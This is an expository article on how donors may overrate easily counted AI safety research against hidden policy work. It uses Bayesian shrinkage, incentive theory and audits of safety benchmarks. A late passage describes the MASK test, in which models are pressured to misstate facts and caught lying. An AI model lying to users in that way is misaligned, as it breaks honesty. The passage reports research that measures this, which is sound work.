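# Legibility bias when AI safety research and AI policy work are scored against each other

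## What makes work easy or hard to score

Legibility bias is the tendency to score work higher than the evidence of its value justifies because its results are easy to see. It arises in AI safety because donors and charity reviewers have to choose between two very different kinds of work. Technical safety research aims to make AI systems themselves safe, and it usually produces papers, code or benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Policy work aims to change laws, rules, standards or official decisions about AI. It consists of research and advocacy, which means trying to persuade decision-makers directly, for example by lobbying.

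One example of safety research is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, that measures whether a language model answers truthfully. The academic index Scinapse lists 138 citations for the paper. For an example of policy work, the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group in Washington, told donors on its fundraising page, *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, that it had succeeded in adding line edits to AI bills. The group doesn't name the congressional offices involved because doing so would break the norms of Congress, so nobody outside those conversations can look up the edits. This would be true even of an edit that protected the budget of a future AI safety office from political pressure.

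To compare the benchmark with the edit, a donor with one grant to give would need a common scale, something like how much each reduces the chance that an AI system does serious harm. The donor would have to believe that other researchers use the benchmark's questions, that developers then train more truthful models, and that fewer people come to harm as a result. Crediting the edit requires believing that the bill passes with the line intact, that the government sets up the office, and that the office one day catches something dangerous. Both chains of events are long and doubtful. The only public number is the benchmark's citation count, which relates to just one step, its use by other researchers, and a busy donor may base the whole comparison on it.

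Scoring AI safety research and AI policy work together raises two questions. Do evaluators end up giving higher scores to whatever can be counted? Which proxies for policy influence have they tried, and how well did those work?

### Legibility and related terms

Legibility here means how easily an outsider can see, check and count what a piece of work achieved. The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the term. His 1998 book *Seeing Like a State* describes how early modern governments, which knew very little about their subjects, introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers to make people easier to tax, conscript and police. Each of these measures replaced varied local customs with a uniform system that officials could record centrally.

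Scott's best-known example is a forest. He writes, with what he admits is slight exaggeration, that the crown reduced its forests to one number, the timber revenue it could extract each year. That number left out the leaves villagers fed to cattle, the fruit, the bark they used for medicines, and the grazing, hunting and gathering. Scott compares such simplifications to abridged maps, which show only the part of a society that interests the official observer. When a state enforces these simplifications, they also change the society. For example, a register of taxable landholders helps create the system of land tenure it describes, because the law enforces its categories.

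A citation count, like the timber figure, records one real product and leaves out the rest. The comparison is imperfect because Scott wrote about states that could coerce people, which donors can't do, but groups that live on grants still have a reason to produce what donors count. Scott also didn't think simplifying was wrong in itself. He writes that nearly all analysis needs some of it, and the same records that served tax collectors also made public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. So a donor who prefers work with visible results is biased only when that preference is stronger than the evidence supports.

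An *output* is something an organisation produces. TruthfulQA is an output, and so is a lobbyist's memo suggesting a new line for a bill, or the meeting where she hands it over. An *outcome* is a change in the world that follows, such as the amended bill or a developer retraining a model that scored badly. Citations fall between the two. They show that other researchers noticed a paper, but a paper can collect hundreds of them without any company changing what it does. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does both research and advocacy, reports a firmer outcome in its yearly review, *AISN #45* (2024). It says that the American and British AI Safety Institutes, which are government testing bodies, relied on its HarmBench benchmark when they examined the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. This is the Center's own account, but it concerns a specific test and model, and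 an outsider could ask the institutes about it.

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the value one cares about. Safety researchers use the word for their own instruments. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) offers 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for a model's hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Answering such questions is the part of the danger that researchers can measure and publish, and it is different from helping someone build a weapon. Citations are a proxy for a paper's worth, but even citation counts vary by source. The reading list Awesome LLM Papers gives the TruthfulQA paper by Lin and colleagues 269 citations, nearly double Scinapse's figure. For the unnamed edit, a donor might use the seniority of the office that accepted it or the number of lines changed, if the donor could learn either.

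*Attribution* means assigning a result, or a share of it, to a particular actor. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. People often confuse the two, but TruthfulQA is easy to attribute, since its title page lists three names, while its counterfactual impact is unknown. Another team might have published a similar test a year later, and many of the researchers who cite Lin and colleagues would then have cited that team instead. For the edit, an outsider can't determine even the attribution, and the congressional staffer who took the suggestion may not know whether she would have written the line anyway.

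### Why policy influence is hard to see

Much of the careful thinking on this comes from outside AI. The political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that foundations have good tools for judging services such as clinics and job-training classes, but that these tools are nearly useless for judging advocacy. A food bank can show progress every day, even if it is only one more person fed breakfast, while a campaign to change a law may have nothing to show for years.

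**Many groups push for the same result.** Teles and Schmitt use the example of the American health care reform of 2010, which followed decades of effort, a conspicuous failure in the early 1990s, waves of reform in the states, and hundreds of millions of dollars in spending. Some of that money went on persuading television producers to write uninsured characters' troubles into their stories. Researchers at Dartmouth College helped by showing how medical costs could fall while care improved. Other contributors were organising for a broad progressive programme and hardly thought about health. Many groups claim to have been decisive after such a victory, but Teles and Schmitt hold that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation.

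The difficulty is partly arithmetical, because counterfactual impacts need not add up to the result. Say the line in the bill is worth 10 on the donor's scale, and two groups asked for it. If the office would have accepted it from either group alone, removing one group changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, though together they brought about 10. If the office acted only because both groups asked, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, and the two sum to 20. The donor therefore needs another rule for dividing the credit, and the text of the bill doesn't contain one.

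Large research projects have some of the same problem. The research training programme MATS lists more than fifty contributors to the WMDP benchmark. The list does not show who did what, but it lets anyone check whether a person is credited. A law, by contrast, names its legislative sponsors but seldom the people who suggested its wording. The Center for AI Safety reports that its lobbying arm won 10 million dollars for the US AI Safety Institute by organising a letter from members of both parties in Congress. Readers can check that the letter exists, but they cannot tell from the Center's review whether Congress would have provided the money without it.

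**Officials and advocates keep their dealings confidential.** A legislator wants colleagues and voters to see a bill as her own. If a lobbying group says publicly that it wrote a passage, opponents can attack the passage as the lobby's work, and the legislator's office has good reason to leave the group out next time. Discretion is therefore part of what an advocate offers. The Center for AI Policy continued to offer legislators confidential expert feedback on draft bills after it ran out of money and stopped most of its operations.

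A group with real influence may seriously harm itself by advertising it, while a group with none loses little by hinting at some. The two can sound alike, so a donor can reasonably distrust both, even though this lowers the honest group's score too. Some influence is public. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, for example, openly co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, with the state senator Scott Wiener. In such cases donors can see who took part, but they still can't tell what would have happened otherwise.

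**Results come late, or depend on elections and events.** California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The Center for AI Safety could report over 4,000 calls to the governor's office and more than 7,000 names on a petition, but these were outputs, and the outcome depended on one official's decision. If he had signed the bill, the same calls and petition would have looked very successful.

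Teles and Schmitt compare the campaign for health reform with the one for a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Supporters of cap-and-trade worked for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a united front of environmental groups and the backing of large businesses, and their strategy resembled the health care campaign's in many respects. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that the difference may have been mostly luck. A donor who scored campaigns by laws passed would have given these two opposite grades, even though the quality of the work may have been similar.

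The score also depends on when the work is graded. An evaluator who looked at health reform in the mid-1990s would have seen an expensive failure, while one who looked in 2010 would have seen a historic success that rested in part on the earlier work. Results can also change after a law passes or a campaign fails. Teles and Schmitt recall that the celebrated Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone in later years, whereas airline deregulation lasted. The campaign for an Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution failed, but courts went on to grant much of what it had wanted. *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a more systematic framework for rating advocacy and includes favourable timing among its nine conditions.

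Papers also take time to gather citations. MATS lists a citation count beside its alumni's work, and two papers from December 2025 on its page have zero. But a good paper can keep gathering citations year after year, regardless of who wins elections.

### Countable policy work and invisible technical work

Policy work can be easy to count. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, has a section on outputs, with a list of publications much like an academic department's. One of them, by the researcher Luca Righetti, estimates how much AI could raise the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. On his assumptions, it might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and anyone else can read, cite or dispute it, so it is nearly as easy to score as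 a benchmark paper.

In the same report, GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that his staff answered a growing number of requests for expert input from AI companies drafting safety policies and governments drafting public policies. An hour on the phone with the right official might matter more than a year of papers, or it might not matter at all, but a count of publications would leave it out either way.

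Some technical work is also hard to see. A researcher inside an AI company who persuades her colleagues to delay a release, or to fix a flaw before anyone outside hears of it, may leave no paper behind. Where technical work can be counted, the counts can hide the same problem that makes policy work hard to score, which is the difficulty of knowing what would have happened otherwise. The Center for AI Safety lends computing power to researchers, and by the end of 2024 its cluster had supported about 350 of them, who produced 109 papers with over 4,000 citations. Few policy groups can offer such precise figures. The Center maintains that the computing would otherwise have been too expensive for this research. Counting citations doesn't show whether that is true, and some of the 350 might have found computing power elsewhere.

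Legibility bias can also operate within policy work, because policy research produces papers while advocacy mostly produces conversations. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) argues that policy ideas have almost no chance against political opposition and inertia unless dedicated advocates push them, and that donors should fund more of this advocacy. If he is right, a donor who rewards policy groups for their publications is funding proposals that mostly won't be adopted. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy and was raising money for it, so he stood to benefit if donors agreed with him.

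Donors may also prefer research for reasons unrelated to counting. Teles and Schmitt observe that foundations sometimes avoid advocacy for fear of looking partisan, and more often because it is hard to do well and even harder to evaluate. Their view of which motive is more common is a judgement based on long familiarity with the field. Either motive would lead foundations to fund much more research than lobbying, so that pattern alone does not prove a legibility bias.

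## How a scoring rule can favour countable work

A funder with no fear of politics can still favour research because of how it turns evidence into a score. The same arithmetic can also push it too far towards policy work. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference.

### Counting missing evidence as zero

Suppose a benchmark and a campaign to amend a bill are each worth 10 points on a donor's scale. An outsider can see 80% of what the benchmark achieved, because papers cite it and developers report their results on it, but only 20% of what the campaign achieved. If the donor counts only visible results, the benchmark scores 8 and the campaign 2. Dividing a million dollars in proportion to those scores would give the benchmark's makers $800,000 and the campaigners $200,000 for work of equal value. The campaign would have to be worth more than 40 points to outscore the benchmark.

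This can happen even if the donor values hidden work. If her scoring sheet has a column for publications and none for confidential advice, the advice adds nothing to the total. Dividing each score by the visible share would correct the error, since 8/0.8 and 2/0.2 both equal 10, but she rarely knows that share. If she guesses that she sees 10% of the campaign when she sees 20%, she will score it at 20 instead of 10. Groups could then gain by exaggerating how much they have to keep secret.

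### Discounting weak evidence

A more careful funder estimates the whole value of a project, including the hidden part, and then decides how far to trust the estimate. Suppose the true values of technical and policy projects both average 10, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of each kind lie between 5 and 15. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2.5 for technical projects and 10 for policy projects. The true values and the errors all follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

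The funder now knows two things about a project: its own estimate and the average for projects of that kind. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, combines them into a weighted average called the posterior mean:

posterior mean = w × estimate + (1 − w) × 10, where w = 5² / (5² + error²)

The weight w is 25/(25 + 6.25), or 0.8, for technical work and 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, for policy work. If the funder estimates one project of each kind at 20, the technical project ends up with 18 and the policy project with 12, because a high policy estimate is much more likely to result from a lucky error.

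Suppose the funder pays for any project with a posterior mean of at least 15, which is what the money would achieve in its next-best use. A technical project then needs an estimate of 16.25 to pass, and a policy project needs 35. Posterior means vary less than true values, with a standard deviation of 5 times the square root of w, or 4.47 for technical projects and 2.24 for policy projects. The threshold is 5 points above the average, which is 1.12 standard deviations for technical work and 2.24 for policy work, so about 13.2% of technical projects and 1.3% of policy projects pass. If the funder knew the true values, 15.9% of each would pass. The funder therefore rejects more than nine in ten of the policy projects whose true value is at least 15.

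Despite this, no other rule based on the same estimates would do more good on average. Policy projects with an estimate of 20 are worth 12 on average, which is 3 points less than the next-best use of the money. A few of them are worth 25, but the funder can't tell which.

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) defends this kind of caution. Critics thought that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, should follow high estimates of expected value even when the evidence behind them was weak. GiveWell replied that an estimate built on guesses needs adjusting towards a prior (what one believed before seeing the evidence), and that most people adjust far too little. It also thought that a formal calculation could seldom make the adjustment well, so much of it had to be left to judgement.

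The discount also applies beyond the bell curve. The economist Vaeth (2025) proves that less precise evidence leaves the posterior mean closer to the prior mean when the prior is symmetric and log-concave (which rules out heavy tails) and the errors are symmetric with a single peak. Policy work may not meet these conditions if a few campaigns have enormous effects and most have none.

Even in the normal case, the discount depends on how much true values vary. If the true values of policy projects had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, the weight on a policy estimate would be 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, the same as for technical work. So to justify a heavy discount, a funder has to believe both that policy estimates are uncertain and that policy projects don't differ much more in value than technical ones.

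The gap between 1.3% and 15.9% also shows what better evidence would be worth. With the discount, a hundred policy applications yield a total gain of about 1 point over the next-best use of the money, compared with about 30 for a hundred technical applications. If the funder could cut the policy error from 10 to 5, perhaps by interviewing officials in confidence, 7.9% of policy projects would pass and the gain would rise to about 13. It would be worth spending up to the difference, about 12 points' worth of money, on those interviews.

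### Taking estimates at face value

A funder who finds the discount unfair might drop it and compare the raw estimates with the bar. About 18.6% of technical projects and 32.7% of policy projects would then pass. The extra policy projects pass because their estimates are more widely scattered, and the funder pays for the ones with large positive errors.

| Basis for funding | Technical projects funded | Their average true value | Policy projects funded | Their average true value |
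|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values, if known | 15.9% | 17.6 | 15.9% | 17.6 |
| Discounted estimates | 13.2% | 17.2 | 1.3% | 15.8 |
| Raw estimates | 18.6% | 16.4 | 32.7% | 12.5 |

The policy projects that clear the bar on raw estimates have an average estimate of 22.3 but an average true value of 12.5, which is below the bar. The funder would therefore do better to fund no policy work than to fund it this way.

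This is a case of the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler (2006). *The Optimizer's Curse* shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, the result will on average fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased. In the simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are 1 apart, it is 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 first published, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. Their remedy is the Bayesian discount, which they call disciplined skepticism.

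The curse does more damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates had an error of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 for the other half, which gives the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The highest raw estimate came from the noisier group 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. With the discount, the highest estimate came from the less noisy group 90% of the time and was the right choice about 75% of the time.

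Real funders can't apply the formula exactly. As titotal points out, nobody observes the true values of programmes, so nobody knows how widely they vary or how large the errors are. Errors can also be shared across programmes. If a funder overestimates how much AI laws reduce risk, its estimates for all lobbying groups will be too high. That mistake won't change how the lobbying groups rank against each other, but it can move all of them above the technical projects.

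The right correction also depends on what the funder wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, shows that picking the best option and accurately estimating what the chosen option is worth can call for different methods. A donor choosing between two grants needs the ranking to be right, while one deciding whether to give at all needs an accurate estimate of the grant's worth.

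### Rewarding the measured task

The examples so far treat the projects as fixed, but groups that depend on grants can change what they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed what happens when someone pays for one part of a job and can't measure the rest. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills tested.

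In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe effort, only noisy measures of some results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. The worker dislikes risk, and more effort on one task can make effort on another more costly. The employer sets the rates to maximise joint surplus, which is the value of the work minus the worker's costs of effort and of bearing risky pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so they do some without a bonus.

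Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the worker's cost rises with effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in the measure. If the measure is perfect, the denominator equals 1, and the rate is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

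Suppose a group's staff both write papers and advise officials, and a funder can count the papers perfectly. An extra hour of either task is worth 10. If each extra hour on papers takes half an hour away from advice, the best reward for an hour of papers is 10 − 5 = 5. If it takes away a full hour, the best reward is zero. If advice is worth 30 an hour and half an hour is lost, the formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, so the funder should discourage papers even though they are valuable. But a researcher who has just written a paper on a draft law may find it easier to advise on that law, which makes C₁₂ negative and raises the best reward for papers above 10.

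In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and careless work is worth nothing. For a fixed fee, the contractor will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, moves all his effort to speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This is an extreme case because he has no preference of his own for careful work, whereas many people who advise officials on AI presumably do care about the advice.

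In the model, weak incentives work best when the tasks compete for the same people's time, the hard-to-measure task matters a great deal, and people will do some of it without a reward. When the tasks can be separated, the model's solution is to give the measurable ones to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A funder could copy this by paying research teams for results and giving advocates steady support. The separation would achieve little if the two groups then competed for one budget based on how many papers they had published, because the advocates would again have a reason to write papers.

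Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from business that fits the model. Anderson and Schmittlein studied electronics firms and found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives. In-house staff usually work with weaker incentives. That evidence concerns employment, and a grant is a looser arrangement than a job, because a group may have several funders and may refuse to change its work for any of them. Grantmakers know the general worry as Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking its goal once people are rewarded for it. This worry became part of the dispute over the Center for AI Policy's funding.

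### Experiments on charity choice

Even without a formal rule, people can favour what is easy to judge. Psychologists call this the evaluability bias. People with this bias give a feature more weight because it is easy to evaluate, rather than because it seems more important on reflection. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) tested for it in four studies with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

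In the first study, 94 people read about one or both of two imaginary charities. Out of every $1,000, Charity A spent $600 on administration and saved five lives, while Charity B spent $50 on administration and saved two. People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 to A or $254 to B. Among those who saw both, the preference reversed, with $310 for A and $102 for B. Caviola and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of a reference point. Someone who sees only one charity can tell that 60% is a lot to spend on administration, but not whether five lives per $1,000 is good or bad.

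Their second study, with 201 people, separated the two features. Two charities each spent 5% on administration, but one saved five lives and the other two. When people saw only one charity, the number of lives saved had no detectable effect on how much they gave ($284 and $316). People who saw both gave $358 to the charity that saved five lives and $60 to the other. They still gave less to an effective charity when its administrative costs were high, which suggests that some of them disliked such costs for their own sake. To that extent, their choices reflected their values rather than a mistake.

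A third study, with 84 people, replaced lives with tons of carbon dioxide. People who saw only one charity again gave more if its costs were low, but those who saw both showed no significant preference. In the last study, 143 people saw one charity that saved two lives. Some of them also read that these were two out of every ten people at risk, which made the result easier to judge but also made it look worse. Those people offered $224, while the others offered $287.

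Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with 250 people in Britain, half of whom read about charities that save animals. For human lives, people who saw only one charity gave £78.60 to the one with low costs and £64.60 to the more effective one. People who saw both gave £34.90 to the low-cost charity and £65.10 to the more effective one. The reversal between the two conditions was clear, but the evidence for a difference between the charities seen alone is weaker than the £14 gap suggests. Spiteri reports a p-value of 0.045, which matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.09. The results for animal charities were weaker still.

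These experiments isolate the bias unusually well because they state the number of lives saved as a fact. Nobody had to discount the number as weak evidence, yet people who saw only one charity still paid little attention to it. Professional grantmakers seldom have such a number, so the results are hard to apply to them. The participants were also members of the public making mostly hypothetical gifts, although Spiteri passed on 5% of the amounts to real charities. Professionals have more time and experience, and they usually compare many applications at once. Participants who could compare charities chose the more effective one.

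However, comparison may help grantmakers less than it helped these participants. Seeing the two charities together gave participants a reference point they had lacked, because both charities reported lives saved per donation. Grantmakers comparing a benchmark with an edit to a bill have no common unit of this kind.

### Telling bias from justified caution

A cautious funder moves a weak estimate towards the average for that kind of work, so the discount is only as good as the average it uses. Take two projects that the funder estimates at 10, one technical and one policy. If it believes the average project of either kind is worth 10, both keep their score of 10. If it believes the average is zero, the technical project falls to 8 and the policy project to 2, the same scores the donor gave when she counted missing evidence as nothing. An average of zero can be reasonable, since many treatments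 turn out to have no effect. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the main evidence that they raise incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. But a funder that treats policy work this way is assuming that it usually achieves nothing, and should be able to justify that assumption.

Underestimating the average hurts policy work, which is less visible, much more than technical work. If the funder believes that both kinds average 5 when they average 10, the share of technical projects that pass falls from 13.2% to 9.0%, while the share of policy projects falls from 1.3% to about 0.003%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on selecting the winners of experiments, reports simulations in which the true effects were much larger than the assumed average. In those simulations, the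 standard Bayesian correction became too aggressive, and the raw estimates performed better than they had before.

Counting grants can't show whether a funder has made this mistake, since justified caution alone produced pass rates of 13.2% and 1.3%. Comparing the average value of funded projects can also mislead. The cautious funder's technical projects were worth 17.2 on average and its policy projects 15.8, which might look like favouritism towards policy even though the funder held both to the same standard.

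A fairer test compares projects that received the same score. If the caution is justified, technical and policy projects with a score of 12 will both be worth 12 on average. If the policy projects turn out to be worth more, the scores have a legibility bias. If they turn out to be worth less, the funder has been too generous to policy work. Raw estimates are too generous in this way. Among projects with a raw estimate of 20, the technical ones are worth 18 on average and the policy ones 12.

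True values may take years to emerge, if they ever do, but a funder can run a quicker version of the test. It picks some policy applications at random, including ones it meant to reject, and pays for a closer look, for instance by interviewing the officials who dealt with each group. If the original scores made good use of the evidence, the new information will raise some scores and lower others, and the average will hardly move. A clear rise in the average would mean the funder had been scoring policy work too low. Repeating the test with technical applications would show whether it had been scoring everything too low. The test works only if the interviews produce new information, because reviewers who start from the same low average and learn little will give the same low scores again.

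## Counting papers, citations and benchmark results

The funder in the invented example trusted its technical estimates because their errors were small, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A real funder doesn't know the size of its errors and may judge it by how exact the evidence looks, but an exact count can be a poor guide to value. If the standard deviation for technical projects were actually 5 points, the right weight on a technical estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0.8, and a project estimated at 20 would be worth 15 on average, not 18. A funder that kept using 0.8 would overrate its most promising technical projects, even if every number in their applications were correct.

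### Papers

A paper count shows that a team finished some research and wrote it up. Authors can post a paper online the day they finish it, so the count is available early. One yearly review of AI safety charities relied heavily on paper counts. The count doesn't show whether the results are correct or useful, or whether three papers contain one paper's worth of findings.

An evaluator can set a higher bar by counting only papers accepted at leading conferences, but counts from different years are hard to compare because the conferences have grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five didn't meet in 2014, so the real growth was a little smaller. A safety group that doubled its yearly conference papers over that decade would still have grown far more slowly than the field.

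AI systems that draft papers reduce the work of producing each one without making it more useful, and conferences were already struggling with too many manuscripts. The organisers of AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of one of the five conferences, compared submissions that shared at least one author to find similar manuscripts under review in two places at once, which the conference forbids. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) estimates that there were probably thousands, some within AAAI and some shared with other venues. Authors could make dual submissions long before language models existed, and the estimate doesn't show how many of the manuscripts an AI system wrote. The organisers also cite a warning that some papers have "negative epistemic value", meaning that they take more of editors' and readers' time than their contents are worth, but a paper count gives them the same credit as any other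 paper.

More direct evidence comes from *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026), a position paper that applied an AI-text detector to the abstracts of papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two more of the five conferences. Scores have risen in recent years for both accepted and unaccepted papers, but faster for unaccepted ones. The denominator in the title is the number of submissions. If a conference that accepts a quarter of 10,000 papers receives another 4,000 worthless submissions from automated systems and keeps its acceptance rate, it will accept 3,500 papers instead of 2,500. Most of the extra thousand places will go to genuine papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Everyone's count of accepted papers could then rise without any improvement in the research.

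This evidence is limited because it rests on one detector, and a high score for an abstract doesn't show who did the research. For example, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, disclose that they used Claude and ChatGPT to edit their prose and help write code, which is very different from having a model produce the whole study. Accepted papers also had lower detector scores on average than the others. If the detector is roughly right, peer review still filters out some machine-written work, so counting accepted papers is safer than counting everything a group posts online.

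### Citations

A citation count adds the judgement of other researchers, but citations build up slowly, so a grantmaker deciding after a year whether to renew a grant will see few for either a good paper or a bad one. Counts from different years are also hard to compare because, after the tenfold growth in conference papers, a paper published in 2024 had far more new work that might cite it.

A citation count leaves out why people cited the paper. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites the TruthfulQA paper by Lin and colleagues to argue that its benchmark mostly measures general ability. That criticism adds one to the TruthfulQA paper's count, just as praise would.

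AI writing tools may affect citations too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) refers to a study of 1.17 million papers that found AI-assisted writing in engineering correlates with higher citation counts. The tools may make papers easier to read and therefore to cite, or the researchers who adopted them may have been more widely cited anyway. In the first case, a donor comparing two groups by citations would partly be measuring their use of AI writing tools.

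### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Benchmark results seem closer to an outcome because they describe how AI models behave. Developers can also publish a new model's scores on the day it comes out. If scores on TruthfulQA rise from one year to the next, a donor might conclude that the benchmark led developers to build more truthful models. Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tested whether such gains could occur simply because newer models are better at everything.

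They first built a single measure of general capability from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on the same scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score.

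Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They measured how well the two rankings matched using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82.

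| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
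| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A company could raise its score on any of these by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The benchmarks' correlations with the computing power used in training were similar to those with general capability, at 0.83 for TruthfulQA.

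To credit TruthfulQA with impact, a donor has to believe that it helped cause models to improve. Models did become better at its questions, but they would probably have improved without it, so the rise in scores is weak evidence of the benchmark's counterfactual impact. The benchmark's design was reasonable for its time. When Lin and colleagues introduced it, larger models did worse because they had absorbed more of people's misconceptions, and the pattern reversed only with still larger models.

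The choice of formula can decide a benchmark result. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score. Across language models, the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while another calibration measure, the root mean squared calibration error, had a 0.20 correlation. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. It works well for comparing two techniques on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes, but across models it mostly measures accuracy.

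A benchmark can also pass the test without being independent of capability. The score on WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for dangerous knowledge, is almost as predictable from capability as the score on QuALITY, but in the opposite direction, because more capable models answer more questions about weapons correctly. WMDP passes because a company can't improve its models' safety scores just by scaling them up. Passing doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random numbers would also pass, because their correlation with capability would be near zero.

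The figure of "around half" depends on which benchmarks the team chose and how it classified them. QuALITY, for instance, is a set of reading questions that researchers use to test ways of supervising AI systems. Scores on the questions may track capability even if a supervision method tested on them is useful. Several team members had also helped create HarmBench, which supplied the harmful requests for all three jailbreak tests, and all three passed. That is a reason for others to repeat the work, and the method is simple enough that they can.

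Ren and colleagues also suggest that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but they offer no data on how common this is. If it happens, funders who reward benchmark gains are encouraging it, since the easiest gains are those that come with any more capable model.

### Later audits of safety benchmarks

Some of the same researchers later built a test of honesty that larger models don't automatically pass. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first give a model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to write publicity for an organisation that the fact would embarrass. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. They count the model as lying if its first statement contradicts its neutral answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Across 27 models,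 training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The scoring may account for part of the negative correlation, because a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs. Still, a high score on MASK is much harder to explain by scale alone than a high score on TruthfulQA.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which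 gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

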